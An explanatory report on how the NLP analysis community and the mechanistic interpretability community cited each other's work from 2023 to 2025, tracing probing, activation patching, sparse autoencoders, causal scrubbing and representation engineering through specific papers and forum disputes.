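# Citation practice and bridging surveys in interpretability research, 2023 to 2025

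## Two research communities and the complaint about uncited work

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining its learned weights and its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes an input. Two communities have applied this research to language models, the programs that predict text and underlie chatbots. One developed within natural language processing (NLP), the academic field concerned with software for human language. The other formed around AI companies and online forums where people worried about the safety of advanced AI, and it calls its work mechanistic interpretability. In 2023, several NLP researchers publicly complained that the safety researchers were rediscovering NLP methods without citing them. This report examines whether the two communities have become less separate since then.

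The NLP analysis tradition dates from about 2016, when neural networks were displacing systems built on features that linguists had chosen by hand, such as part of speech. The networks instead worked with vectors, long lists of numbers that nobody could interpret. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) described much of the resulting research as an attempt to learn how networks capture the linguistic concepts that earlier systems had been given as explicit features.

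These researchers got their own meeting on 1 November 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Brussels alongside EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. The organisers, Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, reported 76 submissions in *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018) and more than 600 sign-ups from people at the conference in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). Two years after the workshop, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) opened an interpretability track at its annual conference, with two of the three BlackboxNLP founders as area chairs. The programme chairs wrote in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) that understanding the best models had become critical as the field pursued performance. ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) reports that the track accepted 29 of 95 submissions, or 30.5%, against 22.7% for the conference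 as a whole. In *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020) proposed the first tutorial on interpretability at an ACL conference and warned that the subject still lacked a common framework.

The mechanistic interpretability community started from different work, a series of articles called Circuits about networks that classify images. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing it in March 2020. A circuit is a group of connected components that together perform an identifiable job. Some of these researchers moved to Anthropic, and in late 2021 they applied the same approach to language models. Their best-known early result concerns attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that work together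 to continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, some heads locate an earlier A, others attend to what came after it, and the model predicts B.

### Four techniques, with an early example of each

**Probing** means training a small classifier on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether a sentence's length is still present after a network compresses the sentence into a single vector. They trained a classifier on the vectors of 150,000 Wikipedia sentences to sort them into eight length bands, then tested it on other sentences. Always guessing the most common band would have given about 20% accuracy. With vectors from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network then widely used, the classifier reached 82 to 87% once the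 vectors had enough dimensions. It also reached 45 to 65% with plain averages of word vectors, which have no obvious place to store a count. This is probably because averaging more words tends to produce a vector of smaller magnitude, which the classifier can use to estimate the sentence's length.

That last result also hints at a weakness of the method, since a probe can find information that the network never uses. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman showed at the first BlackboxNLP workshop that probes did well even on networks with random weights, and Alishahi and colleagues took this as a reason for caution, since the probe itself might be doing the learning. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, supplied a baseline by training the same probe on arbitrary labels and measuring how much better it did on the real ones. Yanai Elazar and colleagues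 (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions changed. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) gathered the criticisms and the remedies. The complaint about citations was therefore practical as well as a matter of credit, because anyone who trains a probe without knowing this literature risks making a mistake that already has a published fix.

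Activation patching is a more direct test of what a model uses. The researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes. The technique applies causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose a model, given a sentence about a nurse, assigns "she" a higher probability than "he". The researcher copies one neuron's activation from a run on a matching sentence about a man into the run on the nurse sentence. If the gap between the two pronouns shrinks, that neuron carries part of the bias. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used a similar method to study neurons and attention heads, mainly in versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, and found larger gender bias effects in larger models.

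Sources differ on who deserves credit for patching. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the fullest history of the two communities, traces the first use of patching on neural networks to the gender bias study by Vig's team and to a 2020 paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, instead credited ROME, a later paper on editing facts in language models. Belinkov is an author of both ROME and the gender bias study, so this is not simply a case of one community overlooking the other.

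**Sparse autoencoders** address a problem with studying neurons one at a time. Fahim Dalvi and colleagues (2019), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, looked for individual neurons tied to particular linguistic properties, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction will have one meaning. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, applied the idea to word vectors, expanding 300 dimensions into 1,000 while keeping most of them at or near zero for any given word. They trained the network to minimise a sum of three terms:

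L = reconstruction loss + λ₁ × average sparsity loss + λ₂ × partial sparsity loss

The reconstruction loss measures how badly the network rebuilds the original vector. The average sparsity loss penalises any dimension whose mean activation across the vocabulary exceeds a target of 0.15. A network could meet that target by keeping every dimension slightly active, so the partial sparsity loss adds Z(1 − Z) for each activation Z, which is zero only when Z is exactly 0 or 1. In the original vectors, one of the strongest dimensions for "internet" grouped "nhl", "writer", "drama" and "soccer". After the transformation, one of the strongest grouped "wireless", "telephone", "cellular" and "broadband".

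Sparse autoencoders became a main method in mechanistic interpretability after Anthropic published results with them in 2023. SPINE operated on a fixed table of word vectors rather than the activations of a running language model, so it is more a precursor to that work than an earlier version of it, and an author could leave it uncited in good faith.

**BERTology** is a body of studies, most of them from 2018 to 2021, of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, 2020) reviewed over 150 of them. A typical study, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Olga Kovaleva and colleagues, 2019), examined what linguistic information BERT's attention weights encode and found signs that the model had more parameters than it needed. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found single attention heads that pick out the direct object of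 a verb, or the determiner of a noun, with high accuracy. Parallel work on translation models also removed heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) reported that pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in one model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Heads with specialised, often interpretable roles were pruned last. The 2019 studies clearly resemble later research on induction heads, but they mostly described heads individually, whereas Olsson's team explained how heads work together.

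### How the two groups failed to meet

The two communities share so many techniques that their separation needs explaining. Saphra and Wiegreffe begin by identifying four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers only research that identifies the causal mechanisms linking input to output inside a network, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models. Adi's probing study is mechanistic in both broad senses but in neither narrow one. Vig's experiments on gender bias meet the narrow technical definition but came out of the NLP tradition, so a paper's technical content does not determine which community it belongs to.

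The history of the two communities explains how the label "mechanistic interpretability" stopped identifying a distinct method. Olah introduced the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels most important to an image classifier's decision. Many of Olah's colleagues had lost faith in saliency maps, and circuit analysis was a real departure in computer vision. But NLP researchers had used saliency methods only occasionally and had spent years studying probes, attention and neurons, so the newcomers to language were continuing an existing field's work from outside it.

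The two communities also shared their work in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invite-only workshops. Some in the safety community opposed formal publication because they thought it might speed up dangerous AI. NLP researchers published at ACL venues, and many did not know that a parallel community was growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that safety researchers may have interpreted NLP researchers' absence from the forums as lack of interest. Newcomers were unlikely to correct this impression, since many entered through AI safety training programmes, and popular reading guides began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022.

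The complaints came as mechanistic interpretability papers began to reach academic conferences. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe collect five social media posts from 2023. Belinkov wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work on its topic. Jacob Andreas remarked drily that the season for reinventing probing had returned. Michael Saxon blamed researchers who ignore the ACL literature, while Yoav Artzi and Shauli Ravfogel objected that particular findings were not new. A sixth post, by Tim Davidson, dates from 2024. Stephen Casper made a similar charge from within the safety community. The posts show that well-placed researchers held the grievance, but not how common the omissions were, and *Mechanistic?* does not count how often either community cites the other.

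In an earlier analysis of ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, Saphra found that over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Neglect of NLP research was thus already widespread in machine learning before the safety researchers arrived. Some of what looked like one community's insularity in 2023 may have been common across machine learning.

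By October 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe saw some convergence between the two communities. Organisers of mechanistic interpretability meetings were inviting long-standing NLP researchers to speak, and some academics connected to that community were promoting tools from linguistics. More of its members were submitting to peer-reviewed machine learning conferences. ACL had dropped restrictions on preprints that had put some of them off, and BlackboxNLP had held a panel on the divide in 2023. NLP researchers were also calling their own work "mechanistic", because the word attracted students and funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe were wary of this because a shared label can hide duplicated effort. In slides for a talk on the paper, they noted that mechanistic interpretability researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach.

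Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP side. Saphra had a paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Wiegreffe published at EMNLP in 2019, and they presented *Mechanistic?* at BlackboxNLP in Miami in November 2024. They thank Olah and Nanda, as well as Belinkov, for discussion, and they credit the newer community with making interpretability popular. Even so, their history is an account by participants from one side. They also assign papers to communities by the lead authors' networks and background. A paper counts as mechanistic interpretability if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment community around it, and as NLP if they have close ties to ACL interpretability research. The rule is sensible because technical definitions separate the two communities poorly, but an outsider would struggle to apply it consistently. It is also slightly circular, since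 people in separate networks are likely to cite separate papers.

### What a citation can show

A citation is good evidence that the authors knew a work existed by the time they published and weaker evidence that they read it closely, but by itself it doesn't show whether the work affected their research. It is useful to distinguish mentioning a work, which means citing it as background, from using it, which means letting its method, baseline or finding shape new experiments. For example, a team training a probe uses Hewitt and Liang's work when it adopts their control tasks.

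The induction heads paper illustrates the gap. Its reference list includes Clark's study of BERT, Voita's study of pruning and a third 2019 paper on attention heads and syntax, so at least one Anthropic team knew of this literature the year before the complaints. The three are entries 26 to 28, which suggests that one background passage cites them all. The list doesn't show whether any of them influenced an experiment.

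A missing citation is even harder to interpret. The authors may not have known the work, or they may have found the method independently and never looked for precedents. They may have judged the work irrelevant or cited a review instead. Inconsistent terms also make related work harder to find. Alishahi and colleagues listed four names for probing alone (auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing, decoding), so even a diligent search for one could miss papers that use another.

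"Narrowed" can therefore mean at least four things, and any one can happen without the others. First, one community might cite the other more often. Second, those citations might make up a larger share of its references. If a typical mechanistic interpretability paper cited three NLP analysis papers among 30 references in 2022 and five among 100 in 2025, the number would have risen while the cross-citation share, the fraction of one community's references that go to the other community's papers, fell from 10% to 5%. Third, the two groups might publish and speak at the same meetings, which makes contact likely but doesn't prove that they read each other's work. Fourth, one community might run the other's methods or build on its results. These shared experiments are the most informative evidence because the complaint concerned repeated work as well as credit, but they are also the slowest to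 gather because someone has to read the papers.

Changing labels also make it harder to count citations between the two communities accurately. Belinkov co-authored a 2024 paper on circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which Saphra and Wiegreffe list among mechanistic interpretability work. If that paper cites Belinkov's earlier probing research, a count by topic or label would record a citation between the two communities, even though an NLP researcher has cited their own work. As more NLP researchers adopt the mechanistic interpretability label, such a count could show the gap closing even if no one's reading habits had changed.

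### A checklist of ten earlier works

One way to compare papers and surveys is to check each reference list for the same few works. *Mechanistic?* cites all ten works below, and each represents a technique or line of criticism that later research took up again.

| Work | Where it appeared | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | ICLR 2017 | Probing |
| Subramanian and colleagues | AAAI 2018 | Sparse autoencoders |
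| Clark and colleagues | BlackboxNLP 2019 | BERTology; reading attention heads |
| Voita and colleagues | ACL 2019 | Testing attention heads by removing them |
| Dalvi and colleagues | AAAI 2019 | Analysis of individual neurons |
| Hewitt and Liang | EMNLP 2019 | Baselines for probes |
| Vig and colleagues | NeurIPS 2020 | Activation patching as causal mediation analysis |
| Geiger and colleagues | BlackboxNLP 2020 | Activation patching to test for a hypothesised algorithm |
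| Elazar and colleagues | *Transactions of the ACL*, 2021 | Causal checks on what probes find |
| Belinkov | *Computational Linguistics*, 2022 | Review of probing and its limits |

The checklist is a small one made for this report and has not been validated. Its choice of works follows an account written from the NLP side and favours the people who complained, since Belinkov is an author of four of the ten and Ravfogel of another. A low score can be justified, because a paper about sparse autoencoders has little reason to cite a study of pruned translation models. The list therefore suits broad surveys better than single experiments, and which works are missing matters more than the total. Four of the ten appeared at ICLR, AAAI or NeurIPS, which are general conferences on AI and machine learning, so a researcher who never read the ACL proceedings could still have come across them.

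## Three works challenged in 2023 over missing citations

The most detailed version of the complaint came from within the safety community. In *EIS V* (2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Stephen Casper argued that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work. Only 4 of the 21 subsections in a broad interpretability survey Casper had co-written the year before drew heavily on work from the safety community. Casper had also often heard people in that community advise junior colleagues to start projects rather than spend much time reading, and had heard "traditional interpretability" used as a slightly dismissive name for everyone else's research.

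Casper's first example concerned circuit analysis, in which a researcher proposes a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network runs, then tests it. Proposing the hypothesis amounts to writing a program that explains the network's behaviour. Computer scientists have long tried to automate that task, under the name of program synthesis, and have written textbooks on why it is hard. Casper pointed to techniques that extract decision trees from networks or distil networks into short programs, and thought that some of this work was making faster progress than the safety community on that community's own goals. Circuit researchers had so far explained only simple processes, for which a person can write the program by hand.

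The similarity between the two problems is a good reason to read the program synthesis literature, but it doesn't show that a result was repeated. One commenter objected on roughly these grounds, writing that circuit researchers perhaps ought to pay those fields more attention but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another pointed out that circuit researchers had publicly compared their work to reverse engineering compiled software. Casper answered that they had drawn the analogy without taking any methods from it.

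The second example concerned vocabulary. Safety researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, and they use "superposition" for a network representing more features than it has neurons. Casper traced closely related ideas to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on "entangled" representations, which by 2022 had inspired enough research to warrant a survey. A 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" for word vectors. Chris Olah's team mentioned the entanglement literature in a 2020 Circuits article without citing it. Casper accepted that the team seemed to know this literature and that a 2022 paper from the same circle discussed related work much more thoroughly.

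Neither program synthesis nor disentanglement belongs to the NLP analysis tradition, although Arora's work on word vectors comes close. The example closest to the NLP researchers' complaint was a shorter one, in which Casper criticized a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on contrast-consistent search. This method trains a classifier on a model's activations, without labelled examples, to predict when the model will say something dishonest. Burns and colleagues call the classifier a probe but, according to Casper, do not engage with the probing literature, where others had already tried probes that need no labels. Casper's criticism was therefore broader than the NLP researchers', and if it was right, citing more ACL papers would fix only part of the problem.

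### Whether a missing citation does harm

One commenter called it a running joke in academia that somebody always complains about their favourite work, or their own, going uncited. Casper replied that the missing citations mattered less than the confusion and redundant work caused by the line of research that Olah's articles had started. As evidence, Casper described being confused and held back by the two vocabularies. Casper also claimed that disentanglement researchers, unlike the safety community, had produced useful methods for building more interpretable networks.

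The commenter thought this evidence fitted two situations. In one, groups within a field work on the same topic in different terms, which is common and normal. In the other, a group wastes effort because it doesn't talk to anyone else, which is a real problem, but Casper had to show that this had happened. To make a convincing case, Casper would need to name a result that someone had presented as new and an earlier paper that already contained it. The commenter added that two papers on one topic seldom do the same technical thing, that papers leave out much of what researchers have discussed, and that starting from scratch can help a field.

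Another exchange in the same thread shows how a charge of reinvention can be mistaken. A reader suggested that Finite Factored Sets, a theory of causality from the safety community, was reinventing the academic field of causal representation learning. Someone objected that the academic survey offered as a precedent did not seem to contain the same theory. The reader clarified that the two approaches were distinct but shared a question, and added that no post on Finite Factored Sets seemed to mention the academic literature. Someone replied that the theory's creator, Scott Garrabrant, knew the standard academic work on causality and had explicitly set out to extend it, while the survey described the problem without solving it.

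The commenter was right about the burden of proof. Casper showed convincingly that two groups had worked on overlapping ideas, but gave much weaker evidence that this had wasted anyone's effort. Separate vocabularies can still do some harm when nobody repeats an experiment. A student who searches for "superposition" is unlikely to find the papers on entanglement, and citations are one of the few things that would lead them there.

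### Causal scrubbing and the work of Geiger's group

Another reader of Casper's post proposed a specific precedent of the kind the sceptic wanted. The reader suspected that causal scrubbing, a method published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rediscovered work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. Their research includes the 2020 BlackboxNLP paper on the ten-work checklist. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that they had known Geiger's work well before writing the causal scrubbing post and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. The team member hoped that a forthcoming paper would correct this.

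Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a method for testing claims about what each part of a network computes. Suppose a network receives three numbers and predicts whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two answers, and component C is irrelevant. If this is right, A's check should give the same result for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The researcher should therefore be able to copy A's activation from one run into the other without harming the prediction.

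The algorithm applies this reasoning throughout the network. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Where the hypothesis calls a component irrelevant, the replacement can come from any input. The researcher then measures how much of the network's performance survives:

performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

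L is loss, a measure of prediction error. L_model is the loss of the unmodified network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. A perfect hypothesis should score about 100%, although a flawed one can sometimes score high too.

Redwood Research applied the test to a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and the team's full explanation recovered 72% of the performance. A simple account of induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns, recovered only 35% in a two-layer model. The score rose to 86% after the team revised the account, for example by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one.

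Geiger's method also starts with a simple causal model of the computation and a mapping from its variables to parts of the network. Like the other method, it copies activations between inputs. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the 2020 paper used an early version of the method to explain why some language models handle unfamiliar combinations of word meanings and negation well.

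The two methods differ most in the predictions they test. In the example above, the correct answer for the input (1, 2, 7) is no. If a researcher copies in A's activation from (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis implies that the answer should change to yes, and Geiger's method checks whether the network's answer does change. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because it makes only replacements that should leave performance intact. It also scores a hypothesis by averaging over the data, whereas at least one of the Stanford papers reports the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis holds perfectly.

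A reader described these differences in the comments under Redwood's post and judged the two methods to be different implementations of fundamentally the same idea. The reader had also thought that Geiger's group made only one replacement at a time, but later noted that its newer papers make several. On further study, the reader found that the replacements themselves differed more than expected, because causal scrubbing can give each path through the network a separate input, but still stood by the main conclusion. Both methods are also limited in practice because a person has to think of the right hypothesis before either can test it.

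The omission is therefore real, but it is poor evidence of duplicated effort, because the team already knew Geiger's work. One member later guessed that something simpler would not have sufficed, because the aim was a single score for a whole explanation. The omission did affect readers of the post, who had to learn about the closest precedent from the comments. Redwood had thanked Casper, among others, for feedback on the project and its drafts, so even Casper, who cared about this problem, may have missed the gap.

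The forum post still does not cite Geiger's papers, but its comments link to a later, detailed comparison of the two approaches, co-written by the reader who had listed the differences. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present the theory behind their method as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

### Sparse autoencoders before and after a reader's complaint

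The second case has a clearer before and after. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on small language models at about the same time as Anthropic's parallel work on dictionary learning. The team had ties to EleutherAI, an open research group, and to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Their autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes

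c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

where each row of the matrix M is one direction in the dictionary, b is a learned offset, and c records how strongly each direction is present. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x and the second penalises the total strength of the active directions, so the network learns to use few of them at once. α sets the balance between the two terms. SPINE, the earlier autoencoder for word vectors, used two sparsity terms instead of one for the same purpose. The dictionaries were also similar in size. A typical one in the newer paper expanded 512 dimensions into 1,024.

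After the authors announced the paper on the forum, a reader asked whether they had searched the wider academic literature. The reader wrote that the paper seemed to have no related-work section and that most citations in its introduction went to other safety teams, and listed seven papers on sparsity in neural networks. One author replied that they had searched for work on sparse coding and found little beyond a 2021 paper by Zeyu Yun and colleagues. The author had seen almost none of the seven papers, called this a sign of "a big hole in my knowledge", and promised to add much more background.

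Cunningham and colleagues posted the first version on 15 September 2023, a second on 19 September and a third on 4 October. The third has a two-paragraph related-work section and cites three of the seven suggested papers. Its acknowledgments list Scott Emmons for feedback. He is presumably the same reader, whom the author had addressed as Scott. This section relies only on the reader's comment for what the earlier text lacked, so some of the other references in the October version may have been there from the start. The authors were also reworking one of their experiments around this time, so some of the changes may not have been responses to the complaint.

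Cunningham and colleagues cite the three added works to distinguish their own approach, but do not use the methods as baselines. All three works concern methods that build sparsity into a network by changing its design or training, while Cunningham and colleagues look for sparse structure in an already trained network. They add that building in sparsity makes it difficult to train the most advanced models and does not always make a network easier to interpret. The paper compares its features with individual neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In the forum exchange, the author had said that they never had much confidence in building interpretable models by default, so reading these papers earlier might not have changed the experiments.

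The reader's suggestions also came mostly from outside the NLP analysis tradition. Of the three included in the final text, only a 2019 paper on sparse attention appeared at an NLP conference. The related-work section also cites a 2021 ACL paper on whether sparse attention makes models more interpretable, which was not on the reader's list.

On the ten-work checklist, the October version scores one. Its 28 references include the study of gender bias by Vig's team, which the authors cite when they introduce activation patching as a form of causal mediation analysis. They then run a patching experiment of their own. The model completes a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the authors edit its activations towards those from a version in which Vanessa replaces Bob. They change only selected dictionary features, using

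x′ = x + Σ (c̄ᵢ − cᵢ) fᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, cᵢ its strength in the original sentence and c̄ᵢ its strength in the altered one. The sum covers just the features chosen for editing. The authors needed fewer edits to bring the model's predictions close to the target than they did with directions from principal component analysis.

Patching shapes this experiment, so the citation of Vig's team comes closer to crediting work the experiment used than any of the three added citations do. But the task came from a 2022 paper on circuits in GPT-2 and the procedure for choosing features from a 2023 paper on automated circuit discovery, both from the mechanistic interpretability community. The authors may well have learned patching from that community and cited Vig's team as the source of the method.

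Most of the nine missing works have little to do with the paper, which doesn't train probes or prune attention heads. SPINE is the most noticeable omission. The related-work section describes only "a limited number" of earlier attempts to learn sparse dictionaries from pretrained models, naming Yun's paper and a 2022 forum report that motivated the project. That description can be accurate despite SPINE, which worked only on word vectors. But the author had searched specifically for sparse coding and reported finding little besides Yun's paper, so he or she either missed SPINE, a closely related NLP paper, or considered it too distant to include.

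The paper later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Conference reviewers generally expect a related-work section, so the authors might have written one without the forum comment. But the comment probably influenced the section's content, given the three suggested papers and the acknowledgement.

### Representation engineering and five years of earlier work

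The third paper is *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). In a post that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected, the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov complained that it neglected five years of work. *Representation Engineering* describes its subject as an "emerging area" that draws on cognitive neuroscience. The project was led from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, but more than half of its 21 authors had university affiliations, so distance from academia in general is unlikely to explain any gap in what they cited.

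Representation engineering combines reading, which finds a direction in a model's activations that tracks a concept such as honesty, with control, which shifts the activations along that direction to change the model's behavior. Reading closely resembles probing. A forum post, *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, predicts that an ordinary linear classifier would detect dishonesty about as well as the reading method in the representation engineering paper, though it might need more data. The post adds that the paper goes further than ordinary classifier training because it also uses the direction to edit the model.

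That second step bears on the old worry that a probe can find information the model never uses. If moving the activations along an "honesty" direction makes a model more honest, the direction evidently affects its behaviour. Elazar's team had addressed the same problem in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property instead of strengthening it. A reader who knew that work would see representation engineering as a new answer to a familiar question. Belinkov's complaint casts doubt on whether the representation engineering researchers saw it that way.

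The paper did use probing, at least as a baseline. When a forum commenter asked why the main text compared the control method with only one rival, which came from the LessWrong community, a co-author replied that linear probing and contrast-consistent search were methods for reading. The paper therefore compared against them in other sections, on tasks that involve classifying a model's activations. That is a larger role than many background citations have. But researchers can run a linear probe without knowing the later literature on its pitfalls, and contrast-consistent search came from the paper that Casper had criticised for ignoring that literature.

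The most relevant works on the checklist are therefore Hewitt and Liang's baselines for probes, the removal experiments by Elazar's team and Belinkov's own review. Belinkov's charge depends on whether the paper engaged with such work and whether its revisions added any. This comparison does not cover the paper's reference list or its successive versions, so the paper has no checklist score and the charge remains untested.

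The new name, "representation engineering", has lasted. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) opens by calling it "a novel paradigm" for controlling the behaviour of language models. The claim is about control, so it does not contradict Belinkov, whose field had concentrated on reading representations. But a newcomer who looks up the term to learn how to detect honesty in a model could easily miss years of research on probes unless the papers they find cite it.

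## Related-work sections in papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three works challenged in 2023 came from nonprofits, an open research group and a training programme. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have mechanistic interpretability teams. If the complaints changed what those teams read, their later related-work sections should discuss the NLP analysis tradition more than their earlier ones do.

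The related-work sections did not grow steadily. Anthropic's fullest discussion of NLP analysis dates from 2021, two years before the complaints. Google DeepMind's researchers added older NLP work between 2023 and 2024, but an OpenAI paper from June 2024 cites none of the ten works on the checklist. Anthropic's papers have no checklist score because the comparison uses the works and topics named in their text, not their full reference lists.

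### Anthropic's papers from 2021 to 2025

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues began Anthropic's attempt to extend circuit analysis from image classifiers to language models. They studied transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with at most two layers and no components except attention heads. Each head reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Because the outputs are added together, the researchers could rewrite the whole model as a sum of paths from input to output and study each one separately.

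The related-work section in the paper by Elhage's team has subsections on earlier studies of attention heads, on whether attention explains a model's output, and on BERTology in general. The team wrote that they had followed the lead of several earlier papers on attention heads and benefited from them. They explained that those papers mostly described which words each head attends to and how this corresponds to grammar, whereas they wanted to account for the full computation. They also studied models that predict the next word instead of models like BERT, which learn to restore missing words.

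Elhage and colleagues' subsection on attention as explanation addresses a debate among NLP researchers. Some had treated a head's attention weights as a measure of how much each word affects the output, and others had shown that this can be misleading. Elhage and colleagues used induction heads to show how both could be right. An induction head's attention pattern correctly shows which earlier word a prediction came from. But the head can find that word only because another head, one layer earlier, has added to each word a record of the word before it. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns would misunderstand what the earlier head was for. The subsection therefore applies the paper's own result to the debate instead of only citing it as background.

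In December 2021, Anthropic's researchers gave probing much less space than attention. They described probing as probably the largest strand of BERTology, said they could not do the field justice, and referred readers to a "fantastic" review by Anna Rogers and colleagues. They concentrated on attention because their models were attention-only, they had decided not to study the residual stream directly, and they preferred mechanistic explanations to "top-down probing approaches". They therefore knew about the probing literature and chose to put it aside, though a critic could still dispute that choice.

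The next paper in the series, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), has a narrower related-work section. It describes sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. For linear probing, compressed sensing, theories of neural coding and several other topics, it refers readers to the related-work section of Anthropic's 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*.

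However, they named the NLP precedents directly on the topic closest to their own method. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had found linear structure in word embeddings using sparse coding. Subramanian and colleagues had done something similar with a sparse autoencoder in *SPINE*, which is on the checklist. They also cited Zhang and colleagues, who used dictionary learning, Panigrahi and colleagues, who used a statistical method for finding topics in documents, and, for transformers, the 2021 paper by Zeyu Yun and colleagues.

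Anthropic published this on 4 October 2023, the same day Cunningham's team posted the final version of the sparse autoencoder paper challenged on the forum. That version cites Yun but not *SPINE*. The two teams were working on nearly the same method but gave different accounts of its origins. Anthropic's list shows that a team in this community could find the word-embedding papers.

Bricken and colleagues also gave a subsection to disentanglement, the research area that Stephen Casper had accused safety researchers of renaming. They cited the interpretability survey that Casper had co-written and explained why they considered superposition a different problem. Disentanglement research usually looks for as many factors as a network's internal space has dimensions, while superposition involves more features than dimensions. Forcing each dimension to hold one feature would make the network discard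 features and perform worse. This explanation answers the substance of Casper's charge, but the subsection isn't good evidence that his complaint changed anyone's habits, because by his own account the same circle had already discussed related work thoroughly in 2022.

*Towards Monosemanticity* mentions the word-embedding papers as background, but the earlier findings it uses for comparison with its own features come mostly from the mechanistic interpretability community. The authors had seen neurons for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) and hexadecimal numbers in their own previous models. A dictionary-learning project by a researcher named Smith had found a similar detector for German, and Wes Gurnee and colleagues had used sparse probes to find individual neurons for French and prime factors. The paper also compares its features with neurons that Gabriel Goh and colleagues had found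 in a model trained on images and text.

By March 2025 the balance of topics had changed again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a part of the network from its input. The parts in question are the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Replacing those layers with transcoders gives a substitute model made of more interpretable features. For a particular prompt, the authors then drew a graph of how the features affect one another. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

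A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the first feature is and w(s→t) is the weight linking it to the second. Adding up all the connections into a feature gives the total input to that feature, so the graph divides each feature's activity exactly among its causes.

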